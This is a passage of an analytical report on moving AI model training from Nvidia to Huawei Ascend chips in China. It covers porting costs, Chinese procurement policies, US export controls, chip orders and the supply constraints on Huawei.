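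Most of the difference probably comes from work that other people have already done. For a DeepSeek model, Huawei and DeepSeek have written Ascend kernels, volunteers have connected them to the usual frameworks, and earlier users have found many of the faults. A new team mainly has to install, adapt and test this software. A team moving an unpublished training system has to identify the operators the system needs, write the missing ones, including their backward passes, and trace every unexplained difference in the results.

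But calling Kimi K3 "closed" is confusing, because Nugraha lists it among models with public weights and its technical report is subtitled "Open frontier intelligence". Public weights let a team run a model, but to repeat its training the team also needs the training code, the optimizer and the settings for dividing the work among chips. The estimate presumably refers to this unpublished software. If so, Moonshot's own engineers would have an easier task than outsiders, because they can at least read the original code.

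These figures also exclude the cost of chip time. Suppose an engineer costs 100,000 yuan a month and a chip costs 10 yuan an hour. The 60 engineer-months would cost 6 million yuan. A run of two million chip-days, like LongCat-2.0's, would cost 480 million yuan. If the move made the run take 50% longer, the extra chip time would cost 240 million yuan, or 40 times the engineers' pay. For a company that adapts an open model on 64 chips for two weeks, the chip time would cost about 215,000 yuan and three engineer-months would cost 300,000 yuan, so the engineers would be the larger expense.

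For a leading laboratory, the delay from migrating may matter most. DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp in September 2025 and V4 in April 2026, seven months apart. A migration that stopped all other work for six months would set such a laboratory back by nearly a whole generation of models. A separate team can handle the migration while the others continue on Nvidia, but the best kernel engineers cannot work on both at once.

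### Who does the work

Huawei has shared the work of moving its customers' training to Ascend. It lent engineers to DeepSeek for R2, as it had to Baidu and Tencent for earlier work. China Telecom's report lists Huawei as a partner, and Huawei belonged to the group that post-trained V4 Pro. It took part directly in every training effort described here except possibly LongCat-2.0, where its role is unknown.

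This help makes the estimates hard to interpret. If ten Huawei engineers spend half a year at a customer's office for free, the customer saves most of the 60 engineer-months, but Huawei still pays for the work. Huawei can afford this for a few important customers, whose models then attract others to the chip, but it could hardly do the same for hundreds of companies. The R2 attempt also shows that having engineers on site does not guarantee success.

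Shared code spreads the cost of development across many more teams. China Telecom's training system builds on HyperParallel, a public MindSpore library, and DeepSeek has published its Ascend kernels. Once one team has written a deterministic matrix multiplication or a fast way to exchange corrections, later teams can use it with little extra work. They benefit most if their models resemble the ones the code was written for, which gives smaller companies another reason to copy DeepSeek's designs. A laboratory with an unusual new architecture still has to do much of the migration work itself.

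### Why companies keep both kinds of chip

After the R2 attempt, DeepSeek used Nvidia chips for training and Ascend for inference, a split that still makes sense for many companies. Inference is easier to move, and running it on Ascend frees Nvidia capacity for training. A company can also keep its tested training system while it learns about Ascend on jobs where a failure does little damage.

Xu Zhijun, another of Huawei's rotating chairmen, told journalists in September 2026 that customers also choose Ascend partly to have more than one supplier, even though it may lag some competitors. A firm with software that works on both Nvidia and Ascend chips can shift its orders if the US or Chinese government changes its rules or either supplier runs short.

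A developer that uses both Nvidia and Ascend chips has to maintain two sets of kernels and test each new model twice. It would also have trouble using both in a single pretraining run, because the faster chips would wait for the slower ones at every step, and the two makers' communication libraries are not designed to exchange data with each other.

Reinforcement learning can be split more naturally, with Ascend generating answers and Nvidia updating the weights. But the update often depends on the probability the new model gives a token, divided by the probability the old model gave it when generating the answer. If rounding differences lead Ascend to compute 0.50 and Nvidia 0.49 for the same weights, the ratio is 0.98 instead of 1, and the training software corrects for a change that never happened. China Telecom stores the original probabilities with each answer because the weights can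 change before a long task finishes. A mixed fleet would need the same records, plus checks that the two kinds of chip agree closely enough.

### The 950DT and the next DeepSeek model

Huawei expects training on Ascend to become common in 2027. Xu said that supernodes with the 950DT were still in testing in September, training results had been quite good, and large deliveries would begin at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. He believed a great deal of model training would then move to them, limited more by Huawei's supply than by its ability to persuade customers. A cluster of 256,000 cards was already being installed and tested.

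The new supernodes address the slow links that reportedly hampered R2. According to 财经网, Huawei says communication takes up more than 40% of training time in large clusters of ordinary servers. In its simulation of 100,000 chips, supernodes of about 4,000 chips raised MFU to 2.75 times the level of eight-chip servers. Removing all the time spent waiting on communication would produce that gain only if it had taken up about 64% of training time. Removing 40% would make a run only 1.67 times as fast. The simulation must therefore assume a particularly unfavourable starting point or include other improvements, and real runs will probably gain less.

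Liao Heng, who thinks new kernel languages have brought Ascend close to parity in software, said at the same session that Huawei had also fixed many weaknesses in the chip. The public measurements of the 950DT so far are of inference. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reports that the first computing cluster built on it began operating only in mid-November, for customers abroad, so there has been little time for a long pretraining run.

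DeepSeek may provide the clearest test of moving training to Ascend. It reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on the Ascend 950 in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). The company now has its own Ascend kernels and many months of experience running a paid service on the chip, neither of which it had when it attempted R2. If it pretrains V5 on Ascend without returning to Nvidia, other laboratories will have a much better idea of what the move costs, especially if DeepSeek publishes the training code as well as the weights.

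## Government rules, chip supply and the orders for Ascend

Chinese companies often have limited choice about whether to leave CUDA. US export controls restrict which Nvidia chips they can buy, and Chinese authorities push them towards domestic ones. Both pressures raise orders for Ascend even if Huawei's CANN software does not improve, so sales alone are a poor measure of the software's quality.

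### Published rules and private guidance

China's policy is to replace foreign products with domestic ones, known as import substitution. The government has published only part of this policy. Officials passed on much of the rest privately, and journalists reported it from unnamed sources.

| Date | Measure | Aimed at | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | More than 50% domestic computing chips by 2025 | New AI data centres in Shanghai | Published |
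| August 2025 | The same share nationwide | Publicly owned data centres | Reported |
| August 2025 | Avoid Nvidia's H20 | Companies, above all for government work | Reported |
| September 2025 | Stop testing and ordering Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D | Large technology companies | Reported |
| November 2025 | Domestic AI chips only | State-funded data centres | Reported |
| January 2026 | 20% price advantage for products made in China | Government purchasing | Published |
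| Spring 2026 | Keep Nvidia chips mainly for operations abroad | Technology companies | Reported |
| September 2026 | Submit plans for buying Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 | Large technology companies | Reported |

The Shanghai target comes from a plan by the city's communications regulator and other departments. In August 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that authorities had extended the 50% threshold to publicly owned data centres across the country. In November, according to Reuters, new guidance for state-funded data centres raised the threshold to 100%. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign AI chips or cancel plans to buy them.

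The other published measure is a notice from the State Council, China's cabinet, which took effect on 1 January 2026. When a product made in China competes with a foreign one for a government contract, the purchaser deducts 20% from the Chinese-made product's bid before comparing prices. A qualifying Ascend system offered at 120 million yuan therefore counts as 96 million and beats a foreign one at 100 million. The notice applies to all kinds of goods, but not to purchases by private companies.

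For ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, the private guidance matters more. Bloomberg reported the advice against the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and the Financial Times reported the instruction to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D. The Financial Times also found that provinces such as Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used domestic chips, which need more power for the same work.

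In July 2026, *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* (Liu, 2026) cited market sources who described direct government pressure on AI companies to use more local chips. Two months later, the government seemed ready to relax this pressure. According to *China weighs allowing ByteDance and Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026), which repeats a report by The Information, the industry ministry asked large companies for their plans to buy the RTX PRO 5500, a new Nvidia card for professional computers, and told some of them that it intended to approve the purchases. Officials appear to adjust the pressure according to how many chips Chinese makers can deliver.

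### The Nvidia chips that remained

The US government has restricted sales of Nvidia's most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded by selling weaker versions, the last important one being the H20. In April 2025 the US government stopped H20 sales by requiring a licence. It decided to allow them again that summer, but by then Chinese officials were discouraging purchases. Reuters' *China Tech Firms Scramble for Huawei AI Chips after DeepSeek V4 Launch* (2026) reports that China later blocked imports of the chip.

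Much the same happened with the H200, an older chip that is far more powerful than the H20. President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow its sale to China, and the US Commerce Department published the rule in January. The department reviews each application separately and attaches conditions, including a limit on how many chips can go to China. By March Nvidia had its licences, and Chinese customers had placed orders.

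The two governments then set conditions that no customer could meet. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026), the US required buyers to use the chips only inside China, while Chinese authorities had told companies to use Nvidia chips only in their operations abroad. By the end of April, no H200s had reached China. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that small shipments had begun by the time Nvidia presented its second-quarter results, but these made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue. Nvidia's newer B300 remains banned altogether.

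Chinese companies could also use the best Nvidia chips by renting them in data centres abroad, mostly in South-East Asia. The Commerce Department tightened its rules on this in November 2026. Nvidia also told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*.

### How a purchasing rule pays for software

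Porting software costs roughly the same whether a company runs it on a thousand chips or a hundred thousand. The earlier estimate for a difficult model was 60 engineer-months, or 6 million yuan at 100,000 yuan a month. A thousand 950PR cards at 50,000 yuan each cost 50 million yuan, so porting adds 12% to the price, compared with 0.12% for 100,000 cards.

A rule that guarantees buyers for Ascend makes it worthwhile to do software work that nobody would otherwise pay for. Huawei can fix a fault in CANN once for every customer, and it learns about more faults when more people use the chips. Developers of inference engines have a reason to support Ascend if their users already own it. State-owned China Telecom has developed and published training methods for Ascend that other companies can copy.

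But a data centre meets a quota when it installs the chips, even if nobody uses them. In August 2025, the South China Morning Post reported that some data centres had trouble using the Huawei chips they had to buy, because their software and their customers' models were built for Nvidia. Part of the difficulty is that the quota applies to the data centre, but a public data centre often rents out its chips, and only the tenant has the model code and can port it. The tenant may be a private company with no quota, which can rent Nvidia chips elsewhere.

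A data centre split evenly between Nvidia and Ascend chips also can't run training jobs as large as its total chip count suggests. With 1,000 of each, it can't take a job that needs 1,500 chips of one kind. The Ascend share also depends on whether officials count chips or computing power. If an Ascend chip does a third of the work of an Nvidia chip, Ascend makes up half of the chips but supplies only a quarter of the computing power.

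Sales of the 910C show how far government rules could take Huawei without better software. In September 2026 Eric Xu (Xu Zhijun), the rotating chairman, said that Huawei had delivered more than 1,000 of its 384-chip supernodes, or over 384,000 chips. Yet the company struggled to sell the 910C in quantity to big private technology firms, despite the government campaign, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI Chip Earns Credibility with ByteDance, Alibaba Orders* (2026). State-backed data centres and telecoms companies presumably took many of the supernodes, though Meituan's 50,000 chips, if they were 910Cs, would account for about 130.

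### The $12 billion forecast

Private firms began ordering Ascend chips on a large scale with the 950PR. According to the Financial Times, Huawei based its forecast of about $12 billion for 2026, up from $7.5 billion, on existing orders, mostly for this chip.

Reuters reported that Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 of these cards in 2026, at about 50,000 yuan ($6,900) for the standard version and 70,000 yuan for one with faster memory. The Information's *DeepSeek’s New AI Model Will Be a Victory for Huawei* reported that prices then rose by a fifth.

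| 750,000 cards | At the original price | After a 20% rise |
|---|---|---|
| All standard | $5.2 billion | $6.2 billion |
| All with faster memory | $7.2 billion | $8.7 billion |

The cards alone do not add up to $12 billion. The rest has to come from the 910C, the 950DT and sales of complete servers and the links between them. If most of the revenue comes from the 950PR, Huawei either sells many of these chips as part of larger systems or expects to sell mainly the more expensive version.

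TechNode (2025) reported in December that ByteDance intended to spend more than 40 billion yuan ($5.6 billion) on Ascend chips in 2026, after buying almost none in 2025. That would pay for 800,000 standard 950PR cards, more than Huawei planned to make for all its customers. ByteDance must have planned to buy older chips or whole systems as well, or to buy more than it could get.

The Information reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered hundreds of thousands of the new chips before DeepSeek released V4. Reuters reported that after the release, the same firms approached Huawei about further orders, as did companies that rent out computing power.

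These later orders could add little to revenue in 2026. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures the chips, needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend processor, compared with three months for similar chips at Taiwan's TSMC. If SMIC had started extra wafers on the day V4 came out, Huawei would have received the processors just before the end of the year. The orders could raise prices and lengthen the wait, but the number of chips for 2026 was largely fixed by the time V4 was released.

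The $12 billion is therefore mainly a forecast of how many chips SMIC could produce and what Huawei could charge for them. Twice the demand would have changed little except the price. The growth from $7.5 billion is also limited evidence about software, because Huawei had to make more chips before it could sell more, however easy they were to program.

In September it was still uncertain whether Huawei would reach the figure. Xu said then that there were not yet very many 950PRs on the market. That fits the original plan for full-scale shipments in the second half of the year, but it left Huawei a lot to deliver in the last few months.

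DeepSeek's next purchase falls mostly after 2026. The company plans to install at least 160,000 950DT chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Bloomberg sources cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). DeepSeek has not confirmed the project. At roughly the price of the better version of the 950PR, the chips would cost 11.2 billion yuan ($1.5 billion). DeepSeek means to use them for inference and has no plans to train models on them, so its reported plan to train V5 on Ascend would need other chips. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* puts the site's capacity at about one gigawatt, with partial operation from late 2027 or early 2028. The schedule depends on Huawei's output.

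### Who is ahead in China

At the same September session, a journalist asked Xu about market share. He replied that Nvidia's share in China was hard to measure, but that based on the data Huawei could collect, Ascend should already have passed Nvidia. Many headlines omitted these caveats.

He is very probably right about new AI chips sold for use inside China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in spring that his company's share of the Chinese market had dropped to zero, and the few H200s that followed would barely change that. Passing Nvidia there is a modest achievement, though, because Nvidia can hardly sell anything in China.

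Earlier forecasts were less extreme. Tom's Hardware cites two, from Bernstein and TrendForce. Bernstein's analysts put Nvidia's share at 66% in 2024 and expected it to fall to about 8% in the coming years. TrendForce projected in December 2025, when large H200 sales still seemed possible, that domestic suppliers would have about half of the high-end market in 2026. Morgan Stanley expected Chinese suppliers to sell about $21 billion of AI chips in 2026. If Huawei reaches $12 billion, it will have 57% of that, and companies such as Cambricon will have the rest. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, also expected those two companies to dominate.

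The comparison changes if it includes computing power that Chinese companies use abroad. According to the Reuters report *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance to shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, and Alibaba had planned to spend even more on Nvidia hardware overseas. Together, the two companies' plans came to more than 60 billion yuan (over $8 billion), compared with the $12 billion Huawei expected from all its customers in 2026. Xu's figure also presumably leaves out smuggled chips and the large stock of Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought before the restrictions, many of which are still running. Ascend can therefore lead in new domestic sales while more of China's AI work still runs on Nvidia chips.

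### What would make a firm buy Ascend

Easier software, government pressure, a shortage of Nvidia chips and the wish for a supplier that no foreign government can cut off would all increase orders for Ascend. But they lead to different expectations about what a private company does when it can choose its chips.

| Reason for buying | If Nvidia chips are on offer | If they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Easier software | The company still buys Ascend for jobs it does well | It prefers Ascend to Chinese chips with weaker software |
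| Government pressure | It buys as much Ascend as officials demand | It buys little more than that, and state-funded buyers lead |
| Lack of Nvidia chips | It goes back to Nvidia | It buys any Chinese chip that can do the work |
| Assured supply | It keeps buying some Ascend as insurance | It spreads its orders over several Chinese makers |

Government pressure alone does not explain the orders for Ascend well. It was already strong in 2025, when the large private firms mostly avoided the 910C and ByteDance bought almost no Ascend chips. But the government also helped create the shortage of Nvidia chips, first by blocking the H20 and then by setting conditions on the H200, and this was probably its most effective way of increasing Ascend orders.

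The best evidence that better software helped bring in orders for Ascend comes from the change from the 910C to the 950PR. The newer chip was only slightly more powerful, and the companies were under similar pressure both times. If Reuters' sources were right that the 950PR was more compatible with CUDA, the same companies changed their minds about Huawei when it offered them a chip that was easier to use.

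Other things had changed too. The 950PR responds faster and supports FP8, companies needed more chips for inference, and they had gone another year without new Nvidia supplies. The timing also counts against software as the trigger. ByteDance's 40-billion-yuan plan became public in December 2025, before Huawei sent out the first 950PR samples in January. TechNode's report attributes the plan to the end of H20 supplies in April and the rapid growth in use of ByteDance's AI services, neither of which has to do with CANN. Huawei had announced the 950PR in September, so ByteDance may have known what was coming, but it had not yet been able to test the chip.

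Software probably mattered more for later orders. A company that is short of chips may spend 40 billion yuan on Ascend before testing the new model, but it is unlikely to keep ordering if its engineers cannot get their AI models to run. The successful tests in early 2026 and the quick start of V4 on Ascend removed a reason to cancel orders.

How buyers choose among Chinese chip makers is another clue, because US export controls don't affect that choice in the same way. Companies that only wanted a replacement for Nvidia could also buy from Cambricon, Enflame or others. Huawei was Tencent's largest domestic supplier in 2026, and one of Reuters' sources expects this to continue in 2027, even though Tencent has invested in Enflame. Huawei's CANN software may be part of the reason, but the company also makes more chips than its Chinese rivals and can connect more of them into one machine.

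### Three million workstation cards

In autumn 2026, Nvidia offered Chinese customers the RTX PRO 5500, a workstation card that runs CUDA programs without porting. It is much weaker than Nvidia's data-centre chips, but it complies with US rules, and China's industry ministry had signalled its approval.

By 20 October ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million Nvidia cards, worth over $35 billion, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Orders from all Chinese customers exceeded six million cards, eight times the number of 950PRs Huawei planned to ship in 2026. The buyers were ready to pay about $11,400 per card, while a standard 950PR cost roughly $8,300 after the price rise.

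*Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent wanted the cards mainly for inference. This counts against the view that software no longer ties Chinese companies to Nvidia, because Huawei sells the 950PR for inference, and inference has moved to Ascend more easily than other work. All three companies had experience with DeepSeek's models on Huawei chips, or access to people who did, but they still tried to buy a workstation card in enormous numbers as soon as both governments seemed willing to let them.

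The orders are weaker evidence of demand than their size suggests. Nvidia had told partners that they might receive only 5% to 10% of what they asked for. A customer that needs 100,000 cards and expects to receive a tenth of its order has a reason to ask for a million. In early November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* cited a Bloomberg report that Nvidia would deliver only tens of thousands of cards, about 1% of the total, over the following months. One of Reuters' sources said Nvidia could make at most three million cards for the whole world in 2027.

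The companies were not necessarily turning away from Huawei, either. ByteDance wanted about a million of the Nvidia cards because its demand exceeded what Huawei and other domestic suppliers could provide, according to the account of The Information's report. If a company would take every chip it can get from both makers, an order for one is little evidence of which it prefers. The orders do show that neither Ascend's convenience nor government pressure had ended large private firms' demand for Nvidia chips.

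By contrast, Chinese firms showed little interest in 2025 in the RTX Pro 6000D, an earlier, similar card that Nvidia had cut down to meet US rules. Stan explains that they were hoping for permission to buy something better. The Chinese internet regulator's reported instruction to stop ordering the card must have contributed too. Weak demand for the 6000D is therefore poor evidence that companies preferred Ascend, especially as ByteDance was buying almost no Ascend chips at the time.

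The US restrictions in November on renting chips abroad reduced Nvidia supply, and money moved to Chinese makers. Tencent is considering shifting up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips and related hardware, and two sources told Reuters that most of the rest would follow if it lost all access to Nvidia. Half of 30 billion yuan would buy 300,000 standard 950PR cards, or 40% of Huawei's planned output for 2026. CANN did not change that month. Tencent had known Huawei's software for years and still planned to spend the money on Nvidia hardware until the restrictions made this difficult.

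The wish for assured supply is harder to separate from the other motives. Xu gave it as the main reason for choosing Huawei. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance's plans for 2027 fit this well, since none of them is replacing dependence on Nvidia with dependence on Huawei alone. Tencent may buy more from Enflame, and Alibaba may buy more from its own chip unit, T-Head. ByteDance intends to spend more on chips of its own design while still buying from Huawei and Cambricon.

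Orders for Ascend changed more with the supply of Nvidia chips than with progress in Huawei's software. Whether private companies could accept Ascend as a substitute seems to have depended on easier software, but how much of it they wanted depended on the shortage of Nvidia chips.

### Supply or persuasion

Xu's statement that supply would limit Huawei more than the difficulty of persuading customers was about training on the 950DT in 2027, and as chairman he has an interest in describing the product as sold out. But the evidence from 2026 supports him on inference. Prices rose, DeepSeek had to limit its V4 Pro service for lack of chips, and Reuters' sources say that domestic production cannot keep up with demand.

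Chip manufacturing and fast memory both limit Huawei's output. US controls keep the most advanced manufacturing equipment out of China, so SMIC makes the 950PR with older machines and gets far fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC would. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC wants to increase its most advanced production fivefold within two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, and that Huawei is adding two dedicated factories. Huawei has designed its own fast memory with the Chinese company CXMT, but it is unclear how quickly CXMT can expand production. Xu expects supply and demand for AI hardware to balance around 2029 worldwide and somewhat later in China.

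The latest US rules could lengthen the queue for Huawei's chips by making it harder for other Chinese chip designers to use TSMC and Samsung. Reuters reported in November that TSMC had suspended some Chinese customers' orders for advanced chips. Huawei loses little because the US government had already cut it off from TSMC in 2020. Designers that lose access will have to compete with Huawei for SMIC's limited capacity or sell fewer chips. Their customers may then turn to Huawei, which can't meet demand from its existing customers.

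So supply sets the limit at present, but only because customers can't freely buy the best Nvidia chips, such as the B300. If they could, Huawei would have to persuade them again, and their behaviour over the RTX PRO 5500 suggests that many would be hard to win. Xu's statement also holds less well for training than for inference. Moonshot AI warned that losing its rented chips abroad could stretch the time between major releases from six months to more than a year. It would have less to fear if it could simply move its training to Ascend, given enough chips, but it can't get enough Ascend chips to test whether that would work.

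The companies' budgets also suggest that Ascend cannot fully replace Nvidia or is not available in the quantities they need. Otherwise, the money that Chinese firms can no longer spend on Nvidia would go to Huawei and its domestic rivals. Reuters' sources instead expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow, and Tencent's overall spending to be lower in 2027 than in 2026. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China." Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity.
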